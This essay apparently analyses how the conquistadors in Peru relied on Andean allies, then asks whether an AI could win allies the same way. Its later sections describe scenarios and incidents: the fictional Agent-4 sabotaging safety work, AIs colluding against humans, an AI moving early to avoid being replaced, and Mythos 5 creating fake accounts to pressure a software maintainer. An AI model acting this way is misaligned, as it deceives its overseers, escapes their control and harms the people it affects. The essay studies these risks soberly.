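Pizarro's secretary wrote that the people of Xauxa, in the central highlands, celebrated the Spaniards' arrival because they expected it to free them from Atahualpa's army, which came from Quito in the north. When soldiers from that army hid in the town, the residents pointed them out for the Spaniards to kill. Near Cuzco, Manco Inca, a young prince of Huáscar's party, offered to help Pizarro drive out the men from Quito. He said he hated them and did not want to be subject to foreigners. Pizarro entered Cuzco in November 1533 and made Manco emperor.

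The Cañari and Chachapoya joined too, though in small numbers at first. Diego de Trujillo, one of Pizarro's soldiers, remembered about fifty of them in Cuzco, led by Chilche, who promised to serve the Christians until he died. In the north, Cañari leaders invited another Spanish captain, Sebastián de Benalcázar, into their country and offered to guide him in the war against Quito.

The Spaniards handled some of these offers badly. The lord of Tarama sent two envoys to Hernando de Soto, who commanded the advance party, and promised 300 warriors. Soto decided the men were suspicious, tortured them and sent them home mutilated. Bravo Guerreira notes that the lord must then have lost interest in an alliance. Kokotajlo credits the conquistadors with knowing which outrages people would tolerate. Soto didn't know, but he could get away with the mistake because so many other people were offering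 help.

Other captains, such as Alonso de Alvarado, did better. He first reached Chachapoya country with a party of thirteen, made friends there and later campaigned with 3,000 local warriors. Cieza, who was hard on most conquistadors, ranked him among the best at dealing with Indigenous people. Diplomatic skill therefore probably helped, but only some of the Spaniards had it.

### Manco's revolt

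Recent historians treat Cajamarca as the start of a long struggle. R. Alan Covey's *Inca Apocalypse* (2020), for instance, follows the transformation of the Andes over decades. This view seems right even by Kokotajlo's "window of opportunity" test, since in 1536 the Incas still had a realistic chance of driving the Spaniards out and nearly did.

By then Manco had got what he wanted from the Spaniards, since the northern army had left Cuzco. The Pizarro brothers bullied him and kept demanding gold, so he slipped away, raised an army of at least tens of thousands and besieged about 190 Spaniards in Cuzco. One of his generals, Quizo Yupanqui, went down to the coast to attack Lima, Pizarro's new capital.

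According to Restall, the Spaniards in Cuzco had fewer than 1,000 Andean allies at first, and more than 4,000 after two of Manco's brothers and other nobles of his own faction changed sides. Restall thinks that without these allies, Manco would probably have wiped out the Spaniards. At their peak the allies outnumbered the Spaniards by about twenty to one, while even the lowest estimate for Tenochtitlan is nearly fifty to one. The Spaniards did more of the fighting in Cuzco than in Mexico, and their horsemen helped storm the fortress above the city, but the Spaniards were still a small minority of the defenders. The siege ended in 1537, when Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro came back from an expedition to Chile.

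Elsewhere, Manco's call for a general uprising failed. Guamán, a Chachapoya lord whom Atahualpa had once brought to Cajamarca as a prisoner, captured Manco's envoy and killed him and his party. At Lima, Pizarro had help from Huaylas, a highland province to the north. He had a daughter with Quispe Sisa, Atahualpa's half-sister, whose mother was a noblewoman from Huaylas. Later testimony credits this noblewoman with sending troops to relieve the city.

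### The Huanca lords' accounts

The lords of the Mantaro valley, around Xauxa, left the most detailed record of what an ally gave the Spanish. Historians usually call the valley's people the Huanca. Their lords recorded men and goods on khipus, sets of knotted cords, and later recited the totals to Spanish officials in petitions, which the historian Waldemar Espinoza Soriano published in the 1970s. Guacrapaucar gave his totals in *Memoria de los indios que yo Don Jerónimo Guacrapaucar di al marquez*, where the "marquez" is Pizarro. Cusichac, Canchaya and Enaupari, lords of a neighbouring division of the valley, gave theirs in *Memoria de lo que Sulichaque, cacique principal que fue del repartimiento*.

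| | Guacrapaucar | Cusichac and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of the valley against Quisquis, one of Atahualpa's generals | 979 killed | 515 fighters, 79 killed |
| Porters for Pizarro's march from Xauxa to Lima | 2,930; 138 men and 232 women died | 1,202 |
| Siege of Lima | 383 fighters, 2 killed | 193 fighters, 11 killed |
| Later battles against Manco and his captains | 1,215 to 1,501 fighters each time | 863 fighters each time |

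Together the two groups sent 576 men to Lima, a useful force but far smaller than the armies at Tenochtitlan. They helped far more by carrying loads, providing supplies and keeping Manco's captains busy in the highlands. Guacrapaucar lists repeated attacks by Incas who demanded to know why his people were helping Pizarro.

The petitioners wanted rewards, so their figures need some caution. The lords explain that the recurring 863 is the number of men they had assigned to war, so the repetition alone is no reason for doubt. But in the same account the valley's men kill Quisquis in two different battles, while according to other sources his own officers killed him near Quito. The lords also say that Quizo Yupanqui died on a hill outside Lima where their men were fighting, whereas Spanish writers credited Spanish horsemen with his death.

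Some of these people were also forced to serve, which makes "ally" a generous word for them. After the siege of Lima, Alonso de Alvarado, whom Cieza praised for his good treatment of Indigenous people, took 532 men from the valley as porters, tied and in chains. When he met an Inca force on the road, he had them unchained so that they could fight. After they won, he made them pick up their loads again and carry them to Cuzco.

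Espinoza Soriano concluded from the petitions that the Huanca had made a pact with Pizarro to free themselves from the hated Incas. Perales Munguía (2016), in *Periplos europeos tempranos y fiestas andinas*, doubts that they acted as a single people with a single plan. Part of Espinoza Soriano's evidence was a five-day festival that Hernando Pizarro saw in March 1533 at Hatun Xauxa, the valley's Inca centre, with a crowd that the Spaniards put at 100,000. Espinoza Soriano thought the festival was held to welcome the Spaniards, but Perales Munguía replies that the Incas regularly held such feasts to renew their ties with their subjects. Perales Munguía's explanation is more convincing, because Chalcuchima still commanded Atahualpa's troops in the valley and would hardly have let people celebrate his enemies. The Huanca lords probably decided as they went along, and once Manco's captains had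 started punishing them, they had little choice but to stay with Pizarro.

### The dead at Puruchuco

Skeletons can help check these accounts. *Violence and weapon‐related trauma at Puruchuco‐Huaquerones, Peru* (Murphy, Gaither and colleagues, 2010) reports injuries from around the time of death on 48 of 258 people over the age of 15, or 18.6 percent. Their remains came from two cemeteries near Lima, dating from about 1470 to 1540. The rate was 25 percent in one cemetery and 13 percent in the other.

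The dead in the more violent cemetery had been buried hastily in shallow graves. Science News' *Inca cemetery holds brutal glimpses of Spanish violence* (2010) describes one skull with two holes that fit an early, low-velocity gun. Another has three small rectangular holes, which were probably made by steel spikes and resemble those on skulls from an English battlefield of 1461. Three more skeletons had injuries that were probably from Spanish weapons, bringing the total to five of the 30 injured people in this cemetery. Maces, clubs and other Andean weapons probably caused many of the other injuries, and they caused all 18 violent deaths in the second cemetery. The researchers found no sword cuts, which is odd given how much Spanish writers emphasized their swords.

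The team suggests that the people in the hasty graves may have died in the 1536 attack on Lima. The NOVA documentary *The Great Inca Rebellion* reported that only three of 70 skulls showed signs that Spaniards had killed the person. According to PBS, the archaeologist Guillermo Cock, who led the excavation, and the ethnohistorian María Rostworowski think the Spaniards needed years and thousands of Andean fighters to defeat the Incas.

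The skeletons are good evidence that Andeans killed Andeans around the time of the conquest, but much weaker evidence of how much Pizarro's allies contributed. The dead seem to have been local people, whose relatives buried them near earlier family graves. Some may have joined Manco's army and been killed by Pizarro's allies, but others may have sided with Pizarro and been killed by Manco's men. The researchers also point out that Spaniards may have used Andean clubs. Wounds to soft tissue leave no trace on bone, so the count misses some deaths of every kind.

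### Was the civil war a stroke of luck?

The recruitment reply depends on how often an invader would find a country as divided as the Inca Empire was. Kokotajlo and a reader called philh discussed whether states normally have internal strife. If they do, Pizarro was not especially lucky, and a similar force could expect a similar opportunity in many other places.

Much of the strife that helped Pizarro in Peru was ordinary. The Cañari and Chachapoya had resented the Incas since being conquered, as some subject peoples do in any large empire, and disputed successions were common among the Incas. But Pizarro arrived at a rare moment, within months of the end of a war that had split the army and the royal family, when one claimant was a prisoner and the other was camped near his route. Without that crisis he might still have found allies on the edges of the empire, but it is hard to see how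 he would have found an ally like Manco, who brought him the support of Cuzco's nobility.

So Kokotajlo is probably right that an outsider can nearly always find somebody to recruit, but that doesn't mean the recruits will usually be enough.

### Where Peru differs from Mexico

The Spaniards were more clearly necessary in Peru than in Mexico. By November 1532 Atahualpa had won the civil war. Huáscar's party had lost its leader and its capital, and no coalition was about to overthrow the Incas. Without Pizarro, Atahualpa would most likely have ruled a reunited empire. The allies objection is therefore weakest for the fall of Atahualpa and much stronger for the years afterward, when a few hundred Spaniards could not have held the country alone.

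Manco and Pizarro used each other, much as Cortés and the Tlaxcalans did. But most of the Andean allies joined the Spaniards after Cajamarca, once Atahualpa, whom the allies feared, had been removed. This fits Kokotajlo's picture, in which a small force attracts supporters by winning, better than anything in Mexico does.

The Spaniards could also stay in command more easily than in Mexico. None of their Andean allies had an army that could have replaced them, as Tlaxcala's perhaps could have in 1521. The Huanca, Cañari and Chachapoya each brought hundreds or a few thousand men, and all had reason to fear an Inca victory. The Spaniards also took over a working state. Archaeologists have counted 1,069 Inca storehouses around Hatun Xauxa alone, and the valley's lords could supply passing Spanish armies with huge quantities of maize. When Manco rebelled, Almagro crowned Manco's brother Paullu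 in his place.

Even so, more Spaniards kept arriving by sea to help the 168 men of Cajamarca hold Peru. By the time Manco's heirs lost their last refuge in 1572, the invaders had an established colony to support them.

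## Could an AI win allies as the conquistadors did?

Kokotajlo pictures AI takeover as a conflict with humans on both sides, in which the side with AI advisers wins. By the end, the advisers have "somehow" become the real rulers, and they use the people who obey them to put down those who don't. In his talk that June, he added that a takeover would realistically be mostly non-military.

That "somehow" leaves a lot unexplained. An AI would need some version of four advantages the Spaniards had: rivalries already under way, something valuable to offer, allies who misjudged the long-term consequences, and a means of keeping control after victory.

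### An AI that uses its allies

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, tells one version of this story in detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that the company's best model, Agent-4, is secretly sabotaging their safety work, and they ask the company to stop using it. But a pause might give China the lead, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it.

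Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. Agent-5 gains influence mainly by being useful. It gives excellent advice, lobbies for OpenBrain and brokers favours between politicians. Officials with access talk to it for hours a day. It convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. The two AIs have different goals, but they make a deal at the humans' expense, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone.

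In this story, Agent-5 profits from a conflict it did not start, as Cortés did. It does not have to persuade anyone to commit treason. Kokotajlo and his co-authors deliberately left out superhuman persuasion, and say the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skills of a typical corporate lobbyist.

But the Tlaxcalans knew they were dealing with a foreign army, and had fought it before they joined it, whereas OpenBrain's committee thinks it is deciding about a company's product. The scenario's intelligence agencies worry that a rogue AI will escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection, which would be closer to what Cortés did. Agent-4 doesn't need to escape, because its owners keep giving it more responsibility. The scenario is fiction, so it can show that these steps are consistent with each other but not that they are likely.

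### Rivalries and something to offer

The United States and China have the kind of rivalry that makes people take risks with allies. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might let the first country to get it bring about regime change in the others. A country that expects to come second therefore has a strong incentive to do something drastic first.

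Companies also compete. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the story to give OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

When more factions compete, an AI has more possible allies, but each faction also has more AIs to choose from. In Mexico, only the Spaniards could supply steel and horses. If several AIs are about equally good, a company that distrusts one can switch to another.

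An AI would have more to offer than Cortés, who mainly brought shock troops. It could do research, write software, defend networks, plan campaigns and give advice, all of which is useful in peacetime too. But the Tlaxcalans had to come to terms with Cortés to get his help, while a company can order an AI it owns to work. The AI gains power from this work only if people have to give it something to get the work done, such as passwords or the right to act without approval. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 doesn't have to ask for such power, because OpenBrain puts it in charge of cybersecurity on account of its superhuman hacking ability and the risk of Chinese spies.

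### Misjudgement and control

The Tlaxcalans had no experience of Spanish rule, but people today have read what happened to them. People today can also inspect an AI system, retrain it or switch it off. The Tlaxcalans could have killed Cortés in July 1520, but no Indigenous ally had anything like retraining to change the Spaniards' loyalties. This difference is probably the best reason to doubt that the conquistador precedents apply.

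How much the advantage matters depends on whether people can tell that something is wrong and whether they then act. In the scenario, OpenBrain's researchers detect the problem and warn the committee, but the committee fears China more. Retraining may also appear to work when it has failed. The rate of dishonest behaviour in the scenario falls during training, and nobody can tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

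In Mexico and Peru, ships kept bringing more Spaniards while epidemics killed their Indigenous allies. An AI would have copies of itself instead of reinforcements, and Agent-5 starts out as 400,000 copies with a shared memory. In the discussion after his talk, Kokotajlo said that empires get harder to run as they grow because messages have further to travel, there are more language barriers and the conquerors lose cohesion. Copies of a single system would have much less trouble with these problems.

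Copies cannot hold territory by themselves, though, because they run on chips in buildings that people guard and supply with power. *AI 2027* includes this constraint. In late 2027 the humans could probably still "pull the plug", so Agent-5 avoids an open coup and waits while the factories it manages build robots, a million a month by the end of 2028. Until it has the robots, Agent-5 is in much the same position as the Spaniards of August 1521, who were safe only as long as their allies tolerated them.

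### Could rival AIs work together?

The conquistadors kept fighting one another and conquered two empires anyway. Kokotajlo also expects AIs to coordinate well, so they could take over "even while competing fiercely with each other". If he is right, having several AIs to choose from would protect people much less than it seems to.

*AI 2027* suggests how two AIs might keep a compromise without trusting each other. They jointly design a new AI bound to carry out the compromise, then gradually replace themselves with it, each checking that the other is really doing so. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's.

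The method requires a reliable way to give a superintelligence chosen goals, which, according to the scenario, nobody has today. If people found one before the AIs did, they could use it to make AIs loyal to people. The method is therefore most dangerous if AIs are already doing the alignment research, as in the scenario.

Competition might also make an AI act too early. A January 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, returned to the comparison with Mexico. Cortés was acting against orders and had good reason to hurry before a rival replaced him. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months has a similar reason. If it moved before it was ready, people might survive the attempt and be warned by it.

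### A faction that uses its AI

If OpenBrain's AI really is loyal to the committee, the committee can use it to beat China and then to rule. In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replace them would remove this check. The report describes three dangers: a leader might deploy AI systems loyal only to him, somebody might build secret loyalties into systems that others use, or a small group might have the most powerful systems to itself.

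*AI 2027* has a second ending along these lines. In its summary, OpenBrain builds a superintelligence that serves a committee of company leaders and government officials. This gives the committee power over the fate of humanity, which it uses in a way that is largely good for the world. China's AI is still disloyal to its makers, but it is weaker, and the Americans get it to cooperate by promising it resources in deep space.

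In this version, the AI is decisive, but people still end up in charge. The allies objection fits this case well, because the faction wins by using the AI as a weapon.

For a long time, though, the committee could not easily tell which version it was in, because in both the AI works well, earns more authority and helps to defeat the rival. The versions differ in what the AI will do once it no longer needs the committee. Plotters who use AI to seize power also have to trust it with the jobs that would let it seize power itself, and once it has replaced the soldiers and officials, they have few humans left to help them control it. Manco Inca similarly used Pizarro to drive the northern army out of Cuzco, and then could not get rid of him.

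### Willing allies or a skilful AI?

If the Tlaxcalans' own reasons for fighting mattered more than Cortés's diplomatic cunning, an AI might not need much diplomatic skill either. It would only have to be useful to people who fear a human rival more than they fear the AI. Safety tests for manipulation could miss this danger, since the AI might not manipulate anyone until late in a takeover.

That would also call for a different remedy. A truce between the rivals would remove their main reason to risk allying with the AI, whereas a less persuasive AI would still find allies. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen called in July 2026 for a deal between all the major powers to avoid a race to superintelligence, so that developing it takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. The Aztec Empire had no such option by 1519, after decades of war with Tlaxcala.

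### What the persuasion experiments measured

Researchers have studied how well AI persuades people far more than how willing factions are to rely on AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The best off-the-shelf model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, raised agreement by nearly 12 points compared with no persuasion. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by about 16 points, and that nearly 30 percent of the factual claims it made would be inaccurate.

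Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. Packing the conversation with facts, or at least with claims that sounded like facts, worked better. This is some evidence against the idea that AI will win people over by subtly reading what each of them wants, although the models could only argue and could not offer anyone anything. The experiments also suggest that persuasive AI will be widely available. With extra training, a small open model that could run on a laptop was as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

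*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. The experiments compared AI's persuasiveness with that of ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

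The AI's advantage came from writing more and faster, which let it make more claims per minute. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. So the AI did not seem to understand people better than the debaters did. The participants were also bad at noticing which claims were false.

Changing someone's opinion is much less than winning an ally, but the last experiment tested something somewhat closer to it. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a fundraiser from a firm that had worked for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political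 actions* (2026), found that AI could get people to sign real petitions, but that its effects on attitudes could be unrelated to its effects on behaviour.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, whereas a minister deciding how much authority to give an AI would have colleagues, rivals and time to think. But the minister might talk to the AI every day, which may keep a small effect from fading. Neither set of experiments tested this or asked anybody to give an AI more power.

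People can also support an AI without any persuasion from it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in its chatbot in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. The protests did not stop OpenAI from removing it from the chatbot again in February 2026. The users wanted a familiar product back, which is very different from siding with an AI against people.

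### The fake accounts

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had set them a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs with seven models, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) reported that the incident caused no real-world harm.

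The agent had no supporters and made some up, which is close to the opposite of what Cortés did. He found people who had their own reasons to fight. The only real cooperation came from other AIs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. That shows some ability to coordinate, but the testers had given all these agents the same task, so they had no conflicting interests to settle.

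There is also no sign that Mythos 5 wanted power. It was trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it believe it couldn't do so within the rules, but it also broke the rules in runs without that mistake. AISI could not say to what extent the agent thought it was being tested.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. These findings weaken one advantage we have over the Tlaxcalans. We can read an AI's reasoning, whereas they could not read Cortés's letters to the king, but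 that reasoning can be unreliable, as his letters were.

### Would AIs prefer to trade?

Some people expect AIs to get what they want by working and trading. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that AIs would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same laws would protect people. If one AI broke those laws to rob humans, every other AI would have reason to fear being robbed next. Seizing power is also risky for an AI that people can switch off, while honest work might earn it a growing share of a growing economy without that risk. The deal with China's AI in the second ending of *AI 2027* is an example of this reasoning, since the Americans are stronger but would rather make concessions than fight.

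I find no good reply to this for the period when AIs depend on people.

This case is strong because each side can hurt the other and has something the other needs. It gets weaker as those conditions disappear. European states also had laws and treaties among themselves, and they often fought one another, yet they divided much of the world between them. European law gave little protection to the peoples who lived there.

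Spain's treatment of Tlaxcala supports both sides of the argument. The Spaniards kept much of the bargain while they needed the Tlaxcalans, but the Tlaxcalans' position then weakened. Human workers and soldiers could lose their bargaining power in a similar way, and probably much faster, as robots and copies of the AI replace them.

Trade could also be how a takeover begins. For most of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 does what the sceptics expect. It mostly follows the rules and does valuable work, and people willingly give it more authority in return. By the time its successor breaks the bargain, people can no longer enforce it.
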